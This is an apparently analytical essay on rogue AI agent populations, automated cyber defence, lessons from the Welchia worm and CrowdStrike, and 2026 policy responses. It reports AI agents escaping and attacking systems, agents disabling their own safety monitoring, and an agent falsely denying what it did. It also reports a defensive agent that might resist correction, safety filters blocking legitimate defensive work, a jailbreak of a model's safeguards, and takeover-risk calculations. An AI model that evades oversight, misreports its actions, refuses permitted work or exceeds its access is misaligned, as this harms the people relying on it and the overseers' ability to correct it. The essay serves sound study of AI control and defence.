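The economist George Akerlof described the simplest model of this problem in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970). A lemon is a used car with hidden faults. Buyers can't tell good cars from lemons, so they offer a price based on the average car. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so some of them don't sell. The average car for sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less, and eventually only lemons may be left.

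The same thing could happen with agents that check companies' networks for intruders. In an example with invented numbers, a careful agent's work is worth $100 to a client and costs its provider $80, mostly for human supervision and record-keeping. A bad agent does $100 of damage. Clients can't tell the two apart, and 95 of every 100 agents are careful. On average, an agent is worth

0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $100 = $90.

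Clients will pay up to $90, so careful providers can stay in business. Now suppose rogue agents join the market by posing as legitimate ones, and there are six of them for every 100 agents already there. Of the 106 agents, 95 are careful, or 89.6%, and the average value falls to about

0.896 × $100 − 0.104 × $100 = $79.

This is less than the $80 that careful work costs. The careful providers leave, clients realize that the remaining agents are harmful, and they stop hiring agents altogether, even though nearly nine in ten of the original agents were worth more than they cost. A rogue population could destroy this market without attacking or outnumbering the careful agents.

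Akerlof also described remedies, such as guarantees and brand names, and people still buy used cars. A client can test an agent before relying on it, and a well-known provider has a reputation to protect. The model therefore fits strangers, such as an unfamiliar agent that contacts a website, better than long-standing suppliers. Agent identity schemes are meant to make strangers less anonymous by tying each agent to an accountable owner.

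AI agents are in one respect harder to sell honestly than cars. Akerlof assumed that the seller knows whether the car is a lemon. For weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done in Australia, so it could not have honestly guaranteed that the agent was safe.

Something similar has already happened with security reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices. At the end of January 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, because fewer than one in 20 of the previous year's reports had been genuine and many of the bad ones came from people using AI carelessly. But in autumn 2025 a researcher with good AI tools had sent curl's developers a list that led to about 50 fixes, and careful researchers lost the reward too. The comparison with lemons is imperfect, because people who send junk for money may be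 the first to leave when the money stops, which would improve the average report.

### What people say and what they do

People often say they distrust AI and use it anyway. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the consulting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those surveyed, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In Australia, the figures were 50% and 36%.

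Use of AI tools can rise while trust in them falls. In annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of developers who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the share who used or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84%. Developers can check a program before they run it, so they can benefit from a tool they don't trust. A hospital that lets an agent change its network settings has much less chance to check the changes before they take effect.

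These surveys are mostly about AI tools in general, and they are too old to measure the effect of the summer 2026 incidents. But they give a reason to be sceptical of any later poll that finds a fall in trust, unless people also stopped using agents.

Websites have acted more forcefully than users. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages, often to train AI models. That November, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on customers' behalf, and alleged that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary web browser. Neither case is good evidence that websites fear rogue agents, because publishers wanted AI companies to pay for their articles and Amazon has its own shopping assistants to promote.

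The Australian portal was offline when Alexander Martin reported on it, so people who wanted the statistics for ordinary reasons also lost access. But there was little sign of a general move away from AI. Xinhua reported that five days after condemning the breach, Albanese described OpenAI as very constructive and open with the government, and still expected AI to bring economic growth and health breakthroughs. His government has chosen to regulate AI developers and plans to introduce a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. He was mostly angry that OpenAI's notification was slow and careless, which a company can correct more easily than it can make its agents reliable.

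### How lost trust could make a catastrophe worse

Distrust could keep capable agents out of the defence against a greater threat. In July, the safety filters of commercial models stopped them from helping Hugging Face read the log of the attack. When Wang and colleagues tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the replications, although the tests were meant to make agents safer. In both cases the supplier's filters blocked legitimate users. A power company that banned outside agents would create the same obstacle for itself, and might discover this only during an attack.

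Hugging Face's staff knew how to run an open-weight model themselves instead. A small hospital or water company probably could not do the same during an emergency.

People might also ignore a true warning. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was accurate, came from a famous company and offered supporting evidence. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They took until the fifth day to confirm the vulnerability, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew. Routine caused these delays, not distrust of AI. But a rogue population that doubled every three days would grow eightfold in nine days, and people would probably take longer to act on a warning from an unfamiliar agent than on one from OpenAI.

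None of OpenAI's agents warned a human about the attack in July. Developers may train later agents to report such behaviour, but the reports will help only if somebody believes them, and agents have a poor record of describing their own actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 136 runs of the ROGUE-AI tests, and in 77 of them it denied the harm or left it out of its final message. Officials would be right to discount what agents say about themselves, but they might also discount an accurate report about a different agent, even though they could check it against other records.

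### The benefits of caution

Distrust also has benefits, because an organisation that gives its agents less power has less to lose if one of them is misaligned or makes a mistake. In 135 runs of the ROGUE-AI tests, a simulated user had to approve risky actions, and none of the five models caused harm. GPT-5.6-luna finished 26% of its tasks with approval required and 40% without any defence, while the other four models finished a larger share with approval. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of runs covered different incidents.

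Specific warnings helped more than general suspicion. When the researchers attached a note to each tool's output that named the danger and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs. When they only repeated the rule the agent was supposed to follow, the models still caused harm in at least two thirds of runs.

Caution could therefore reduce the risk of a takeover even if it weakened the defence. In the earlier invented example, the risk was 0.3%: a 5% chance of an attempt, times 20% that it escapes detection, times 30% that it then succeeds. If organisations shut out good defensive agents and attempts escape detection 30% of the time, the risk rises to 0.45%. But suppose the same distrust also leads companies to deploy powerful systems more slowly and with less access, so that the chance of an attempt falls to 3%. The risk is then

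0.03 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0027, or 0.27%,

which is slightly lower than before anyone lost trust. With these numbers, caution has to prevent at least a third of attempts to make up for the weaker defence.

Organisations can get much of the benefit of banning agents, with fewer of the drawbacks, by limiting what agents may do. A company can keep an agent away from live databases and still let it read security logs. It can also test a few defensive agents in advance and decide which to admit in an emergency. Human approval is harder to preserve in an emergency because it takes time. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, starting on a Saturday.

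## The Welchia worm of 2003 and AI systems that defend without waiting for people

An organisation that can't wait for a person to approve each step can let software respond to an attack on its own. In August 2003 someone released software that did this on other people's computers without their permission. A worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and making computers restart. About a week later a second worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It was also programmed to delete itself at the start of 2004.

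Welchia's author may not have meant well. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, point out that Welchia also opened a back door on the computers it entered. They think its author made it remove Blaster and close the flaw to keep a competitor out. Welchia disrupted networks far more than Blaster did.

### What Welchia disrupted

Welchia searched for new computers to infect by sending a rapid stream of pings, short messages that check whether there is a computer at a given address. When many machines on one network did this at once, the network had little capacity left for other traffic.

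The network that the US Navy shares with the Marine Corps had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm. The software did not recognise Welchia, which was supposedly meant to remove Blaster. Welchia slowed web access on 50,000 computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), and the Navy needed about two days to contain it.

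Welchia also hit Air Canada, whose passengers queued in Vancouver while staff checked them in by hand. In Kentucky it interfered with the state computers that handle Medicaid, food stamps and child support. A state official quoted in CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* said the worm did little harm to a PC itself, but that its scans could slow the PC so much that it might as well have been off. The security company Symantec said Welchia's traffic was making it harder for administrators to clean up Blaster.

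In September the worm reached the US State Department, which lost the system it used to check visa applicants against nearly 15 million records of suspected terrorists and criminals. The system was down from noon until 9 p.m., and the department issued no visas during the outage. Welchia had not infected the system, and a spokeswoman said in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* that it went down because the department had quarantined its network as a precaution.

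Automatic defence worked better at two financial institutions. *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* (Poulsen, 2003) reports that Welchia infected some of their cash machines, which began scanning for other computers to infect. The unusual traffic set off the institutions' intrusion detection systems, which cut off the infected machines without waiting for a person. In many cases technicians cleaned the machines the same day. The detection software could only disconnect machines that their owner had chosen to protect with it, whereas Welchia could run whatever its author wanted on any computer it could break into.

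### Trying to outrun a worm

Weaver and Ellis simulated a race between a harmful worm and an equally fast helpful one across 300,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried 200 addresses a second. The helpful worm started from a single machine once the harmful one had infected 30, or 0.01% of the total. In the median run, the helpful worm protected less than 3% of the machines.

The head start alone roughly explains this result. If the harmful worm has 30 machines when the helpful worm has 1, and both grow at the same rate, the helpful worm should end up with about 1 machine in 31. At the simulated speed, the harmful worm infects its first 30 machines in only about four minutes. Even a helpful worm released at the same moment as the harmful one would save only half of the machines.

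Rogue AI agents have so far been much slower. In Palisade's experiment, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a population that doubled at that pace would need two and a half to five hours to reach 30 copies. A person could approve a response in that time, but only if somebody noticed the first copy almost immediately, and companies typically take days to detect an intruder.

### Why defenders give software more authority

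Defenders who have noticed an attack may still lose time waiting for permission to act. Suppose an intruder enters a company's network at 02:00 and doubles the number of servers it controls every 15 minutes. An alarm goes off at 02:10, and cutting off the affected servers takes five minutes once the decision is made.

| | A manager at home approves | A night-shift analyst approves | Software acts alone |
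|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 02:00 | 02:00 | 02:00 |
| Alert | 02:10 | 02:10 | 02:10 |
| Approval | 03:10 | 02:30 | Not needed |
| Containment | 03:15 | 02:35 | 02:15 |
| Servers lost | 32 | 5 | 2 |

The number of servers lost starts at one and doubles every 15 minutes until containment. For the manager, containment takes 75 minutes, so the number doubles five times and reaches 32.

Software that acts alone will also act on false alarms. If each lost server costs $10,000, the software saves $300,000 compared with the manager. If there are 100 false alarms for every real intrusion, and each cuts off a healthy server at a cost of $500, the saving falls to $250,000, which is still a good reason to automate. Compared with the night-shift analyst, though, the software saves only $30,000 on lost servers and costs $50,000 in false alarms. A company that already has someone awake to check the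 alarms would do better to leave the decision to that person.

The analyst's advantage disappears if attackers get faster. If the intruder doubled the number of servers it controlled every five minutes, the analyst would lose 128 servers and the software would lose 8. A company that couldn't afford a night shift would have a reason to automate even against the slower intruder.

Companies would therefore probably start by giving software standing permission to do one thing, such as disconnecting a server that is clearly infected. After the next successful attack, they would extend that permission to cover what it had missed. The Navy's experience in 2003 was similar. It had been testing Microsoft's patch for weeks because earlier patches had caused problems. After Welchia, Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said the Navy had been "erring on the side of caution" and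 that he would have rushed the patch out if he had known what was coming.

The Navy had learned to delay patches after some bad ones, then learned to install them faster after Welchia. A loss can therefore lead an organisation to reduce software's permission to act without people, as well as to expand it. A rogue AI population would make expansion more likely, because companies would suffer frequent break-ins and only occasional failures of their own defences. With four intrusions a year, the company in the example saves $1 million by letting software act in place of the manager. If a serious mistake by the software would cost $50 million, automation saves money on average as long as the chance of such a mistake is below 2% a year. With 40 intrusions a year, the company could accept a chance of up to 20%.

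In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET describes a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face the month before. The timeline showed that the attack was slow enough to stop, so speed was not the main problem. OpenAI concluded that automated defence has to catch up with what its models can do in an attack. Anscombe concluded instead that people had failed to control their own agents, though he agrees that defenders must prepare for criminals who remove such controls on purpose. He is right about OpenAI, whose staff had weeks of warning, but a victim with no warning would have more reason to want automated defence.

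### What AI can already do for defenders

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to see whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws by themselves. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together the systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semi-final a year earlier, competing systems had found 37% and repaired 25%.

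The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 such flaws. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source so that defenders could use them, but attackers can also use them to look for flaws.

These results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. In July 2026 Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to work out within hours what the attackers had done. This is stronger evidence than a competition because the attack was real and the attackers were AI agents.

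None of this required people to give up much control. The developers of a program can read a patch before they accept it, and Hugging Face's staff could check the AI's account against the log. Defenders give up much more control when they let a defensive agent change live systems before anyone has checked the changes. A defensive agent is an AI agent authorised to detect, block or remove hostile software or agents. The DARPA competition doesn't show how well such an agent would perform against an opponent that was trying to mislead it.

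### RAND's options against a rogue AI

The boldest proposals would send defensive AI into computers that the defenders don't own. Vermeer (2025) assessed this idea and two others for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He wanted measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and worldwide against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. That threat is far worse than a population living on TV boxes.

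One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States with a strong pulse. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and the large data centres that would be the main targets might weaken it most. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might think they were under nuclear attack.

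Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably wouldn't work for long. The most practical target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But people need the names much more than software does, and a capable AI could use the addresses directly. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

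Vermeer's third option is purpose-built AI, in two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would spread through the same computers and delete the rogue AI. Both would have to be good at breaking into systems and staying there.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI would have to be capable enough to beat the rogue AI and also stay under human control, and he suspects it may be impossible to do both, because restrictions that keep it obedient could also make it lose. A kill switch in digital vermin would let people remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it, so Vermeer treats it as optional.

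Vermin without a kill switch would be very hard to distinguish from a rogue AI population, because they would copy themselves, replace their losses and take other people's computing power. Welchia was more limited because its author gave it an expiry date.

Hunter/killer AI is close to what Weaver and Ellis call a white worm, and some of their objections apply to it. Attackers often close the flaw they came in through, which keeps out later worms that rely on it, and a rogue agent could do the same. Weaver and Ellis also argue that a helpful worm can't count on being faster than a harmful one, because the harmful worm's author can copy any improvement. This objection is weaker against hunter/killer AI, since a government could give its hunters whole data centres, as Vermeer notes, and a rogue population on hijacked devices couldn't match that computing power.

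Weaver and Ellis also warn that a country might treat another government's worm as an act of war if it did enough damage there. An American hunter/killer AI that entered Chinese computers would carry this risk, as would the attacks on infected data centres that players proposed in RAND's exercise. Telling Beijing in advance would help. Vermeer concludes that planning and coordination before a crisis matter more than any of the three options. He also considers prevention most important, because existing tools would probably fail.

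### How an authorised defender can fail

Welchia entered computers without their owners' permission, but security software that customers had installed themselves later caused a much larger disruption. CrowdStrike's customers had given its software deep access to Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update meant to help detect new methods of attack, and the update crashed the computers that received it.

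CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). That is more than four times as many devices as the Kimwolf botnet had at its peak. TechTarget reported that the crashes halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Withdrawing the update did not revive the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

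CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains how the faulty file reached customers. The company released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay a version or two behind. It did neither for "rapid response" updates, which exist to keep up with attackers. A program that checked these updates had a bug and approved the faulty one. CrowdStrike says it relied on that program, a test from March and the success of earlier updates of the same kind.

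People may stop checking a defensive agent for the same reason. After it has made a thousand correct decisions, checking the next one feels like a waste of time, and there may be too many to check anyway. CrowdStrike's update was a settings file that couldn't plan, but a defensive agent that misjudged what was hostile could keep acting on the mistake, and might resist attempts to correct it if it took them for part of an attack.

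An error also does more damage when many organisations depend on the same defender. Suppose 1,000 companies each have defences with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If they use unrelated products, about ten companies will have a bad failure each year, at different times. If they all use the same product and it fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 will fail on the same day about once a century. The average number of failures is the same, but a coordinated takeover attempt on that day would meet almost no working defences. An attacker who could cause the failure would not have to wait for it to happen by chance.

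### A defender that is itself misaligned

A defensive agent may need to read logs, replace passwords, disconnect servers and stop other programs. METR expected a large rogue deployment to leave traces in a company's logs, but a misaligned defensive agent responsible for reading those logs could ignore the traces. It would also already have much of the access that other misaligned systems would need to steal.

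In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both had considered whether to leave the safeguards in place but treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied what it had done. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI also found several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

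The company said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The agents may only have been pursuing their tasks too aggressively, and the reports do not show that they were seeking power. Although they weren't defensive agents, they had enough access to weaken a safeguard while doing something else, and a defensive agent would probably have more access.

The earlier invented takeover example, with its risk of 0.3% (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30), can show how much this matters. If defensive agents halve the chance that an attempt escapes detection, to 10%, the risk falls to 0.15%. Now suppose that one attempt in ten comes from a misaligned defensive agent, or from an attacker who has taken control of one. These attempts escape detection 80% of the time and then succeed 60% of the time. The risk becomes

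0.05 × (0.90 × 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.00375, or about 0.38%.

This is higher than with no defensive agents, even though the agents catch far more of the other attempts. With these numbers, the agents reduce the overall risk only if fewer than about one attempt in 15 goes through a defender.

### Keeping control without slowing down

Defenders can get most of the speed without giving an agent so much power. The software that protected the cash machines had only narrow permissions. A company could let a defensive agent disconnect up to ten servers by itself and require a person to approve anything more. In the 02:00 intrusion example, the agent would contain the attack after disconnecting two servers, without reaching the limit. If an error led it to try to disconnect 500 servers, a person would have to approve it first.

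Attackers could exploit even a narrow permission, for example by making healthy servers look infected so that the agent disconnected them. The narrowness of the permission would keep the damage small, and staff could reconnect the servers. Defenders should therefore prefer actions that they can undo, such as disconnecting a server instead of wiping it. Even these actions can cause permanent harm, for example if a hospital patient's treatment is delayed while a server is offline.

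After the emergency, staff can also review what the agent did. They need records that the agent can't change and enough time to read at least a sample of them. A review can't undo a successful takeover, so it is most useful for catching small abuses of authority before a company extends an agent's permissions.

Updates to the defender can go out in stages. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike said it would send rapid updates to a small group of computers first, test how to reverse them, and give customers more control over when they receive them. If the faulty update had gone to only 1% of the same computers, it would have crashed 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

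Deploying a defense in stages takes time. The harmful worm in Weaver and Ellis's simulation would infect nearly every vulnerable machine in about half an hour, so a defender that spent an hour on the first stage would be too late. Rogue agents as slow as those in Palisade's experiment would double in number once or twice in that hour. That growth is harmful, but usually much less so than crashing every protected computer.

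Refusing all automation also has drawbacks. When Welchia arrived, the Navy was about to install a patch that would have kept it out. An automatic rule that paused any test after a security alert might have stopped OpenAI's agents in June 2026, before they attacked Hugging Face. If a paused test was harmless, staff could have restarted it the next day.

Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management, in which owners install a small program that accepts updates from an administrator they trust. It reaches only machines whose owners have agreed to it, and it can be faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for them. This works well for a company or a navy, but much less well for cheap TV boxes in people's homes, which may have no administrator and get no updates. Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, calls it a terrible idea to patch people's machines without their consent, though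 he recognises that a helpful worm is tempting because home users often don't install patches. If rogue agents settled on millions of these home devices, a government that wanted to remove them quickly would have to get the owners or manufacturers to act, or break into the devices itself.

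## Government measures of 2026 and the case for central control of AI

To keep rogue agents from getting models, computers and accounts, a government would need power over the companies that supply them. If it succeeded, it would not have to track down agents on people's TV boxes. Several governments took or sought such power in 2026. They gave rogue agents as the reason for some of these measures, but the most forceful one, which took two leading models offline worldwide, had nothing to do with rogue agents.

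### The US executive order and the withdrawn models

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order about models with advanced hacking abilities, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the government can help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The order mentions AI agents only as tools that criminals might use to access data.

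Ten days later the government used a much stronger power, export controls. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

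The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic later tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could write the same exploit code. The dispute was about people misusing a model, and neither side suggested that agents were out of control.

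The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, it is also unclear whether answering a prompt over the internet exports anything, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

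The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its most capable models. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States still has no standard way to assess such risks and no proportionate remedy for them.

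In August the administration finalised the voluntary framework the order had called for, but did not publish it. In mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. That is plausible, because any company considering declining will remember what happened to Anthropic in June.

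### Measures that cite agents out of control

In July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model after a serious incident, such as a loss of control, or unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). A company that ignored the order could pay up to $20 million a day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

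Lawmakers cited the escape of OpenAI's models as a reason for the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). But the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its sponsors must already have been worried about loss of control.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had safety rules in place, and ban superintelligence permanently. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes systems that could easily be modified to reach human level, so it may cover some of today's models. The agency would monitor leading systems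 at every stage, including before release, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Rogue agents were a large part of the stated case for this bill. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and quoted messages from the July message board. It also raised concerns about bioweapons and about the power of a few technology companies, which Sanders had other reasons to oppose. The bill has not become law.

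Of these measures, Australia's plans respond most directly to an agent's actions. Bot Mutiny reports that the review after the Medicare incident recommended that the government consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and agents' cyber incidents within a set time. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the review also raised possible criminal charges for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the planned regulator as a response to the breach.

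But the breach doesn't explain all of Australia's AI policy. In July, two months before OpenAI reported the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national framework covering copyright, education, jobs and energy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026).

| Measure in 2026 | Who holds the power | Main limits | Were rogue agents the stated reason? |
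|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June | The NSA decides which models are covered | Developers take part voluntarily | No |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June | The Commerce Department | Doubtful legal basis, and lifted after 18 days | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July | The Department of Homeland Security | Only after a serious incident | Partly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced in September | A new federal agency | Mainly the bill's definitions, which are broad | Partly |
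| Australian plans, November | A planned safety regulator | Mostly proposals, with laws still to come | Largely |

### Checks on who rents computing power

A law could require cloud companies to verify customers' identities before renting them powerful chips, as banks do when someone opens an account. The company would ask for a passport or business registration, compare it with the payment details, and refuse or report customers it could not verify. RepliBench found in 2025 that models struggled with identity checks, so such a law might slow down a rogue AI population.

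How much it helps depends on where the agents run. Suppose each agent produces 1.5 successors on average, half of them on rented servers, and that checks stop four out of five rentals. The average falls to

1.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9,

and the population dies out. If only a fifth of the successors run on rented servers, the average is

1.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 1.26,

and the population keeps growing. Agents that found renting difficult would also have more reason to steal. The checks do nothing about hijacked TV boxes, and they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from using another customer's application on Modal, because that customer was genuine.

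Rules written for AI developers may also set the threshold too high. In 2023 the Biden administration told companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations. The two million hijacked devices that Zhou and Freeman describe, with the computing power of about 40 H100s, would need roughly 200 years to do that many operations. But a rogue population only has to run models, which takes far less computing than training them. The checks would therefore have to cover quite small customers.

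### Agent identity schemes

In a typical agent identity scheme, an agent's owner registers with an issuer and receives a cryptographic key. The agent uses the key to sign its requests, and a website checks the signature against a public register. If the agent causes trouble, the website's operator knows whom to contact, and the issuer can cancel the key.

This might have helped in the Medicare case. The agent was doing ordinary research through a public website, so it would probably have shown its identity if OpenAI had given it one. Services Australia could then have contacted OpenAI in June instead of hearing from the company in September.

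Rogue agents, however, would not register. The scheme works against them only if websites turn away every unregistered agent, and even then an agent could pretend to be a person or steal a registered agent's key. Websites also have to check the signatures, and at least one of OpenAI's agents failed to check them in July. A valid key shows who is responsible for an agent, but they may no longer control it.

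The standards barely exist yet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity among the missing infrastructure. It distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, which nobody governs. An organisation's own controls have less reach in each successive setting, and the least on the open internet, where a rogue population would operate.

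### Licences to deploy models

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it. The regulator could test whether the model can copy itself and, if it can, refuse a licence or demand better safeguards. Licensing would keep stronger models away from people who might start a rogue population. A provider that could lose its licence would also have good reason to cut off rogue agents using its service.

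Licensing can't control open-weight models that people have already downloaded, such as the Qwen model that copied itself across four machines, and no regulator can recall them. The withdrawal of Fable 5 had a similar weakness if Anthropic's tests are right, because other models that could write the same exploit code remained available.

Deployment licences would also not have covered the two best-known incidents of 2026. An unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent in Australia ran on a model still in training. To cover these incidents, a regulator would have had to supervise the companies' internal tests, as the agency in Sanders and Casar's bill would.

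The gaps in these controls partly overlap, so someone can avoid all three by starting a population with an old open-weight model on hijacked devices and letting the agents pose as people. To close the gaps, a government would need the power to monitor ordinary computers and their users, which is far more power than any government sought in 2026.

### Bostrom's argument for central control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a power of that size in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed so far, but one could be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from simple materials. His argument runs roughly as follows:

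1. People keep inventing things, and they cannot put an invention back in the urn.
2. At some point they may invent something that makes it easy for a few people, or even one, to cause mass destruction.
3. Motives vary so much that somebody would use it, even at great cost to themselves.
4. States cannot police people closely enough to stop every attempt beforehand, and no authority can make all states cooperate.
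5. Devastation is then extremely likely unless the world acquires highly effective preventive policing and global governance.

Destructive motives can be very rare and still make the disaster likely. If a million people could cause it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year is 63%. Bostrom also considered restricting technology and changing people's motives, but doubted that either could be thorough enough.

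Much of this applies to rogue AI. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and one person can release an agent that copies itself. The argument is weakest on mass destruction. Bostrom's threshold is harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Nothing known about populations on TV boxes suggests harm near that scale. A population could still contribute to such a disaster by making a takeover more likely, but in the earlier invented example it raised the risk from 0.3% to 0.75%, which is far from making devastation extremely likely.

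Preventive policing might also come too late, because it is meant to catch people before they act. Once the agents were loose, a government would have to search computers instead. The argument therefore supports strict control of any models that could start a much more dangerous population, more than it supports mass surveillance against the kind that seems possible now.

Bostrom is more cautious than some summaries of his paper suggest. He does not claim to have shown that the world is vulnerable, and he accepts that surveillance on this scale could help a tyrant. Building such a system only for emergencies would be risky too, since somebody might switch it on for other reasons.

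### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Robert Higgs, an American economist, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments gain power in a crisis and afterwards give back only some of it, so their power ratchets up from one crisis to the next. He based this on the United States in the world wars and the Great Depression. In his account, the growth includes new legal powers as well as spending. Courts approve these powers, officials and businesses come to depend on them, and the public gets used to them. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in the First World War, and in 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country.

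Critics doubt that the ratchet is so regular. In a 1993 study of US federal spending, the economist Randall Holcombe found little evidence that ratchets explained its growth. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule objected in 2003 that supporters of the idea do not explain why emergency powers should only grow, when governments have repealed many wartime restrictions. These are good reasons to reject the ratchet as a general rule, but they do not settle whether a particular power will last, and legal precedents are harder to measure than spending.

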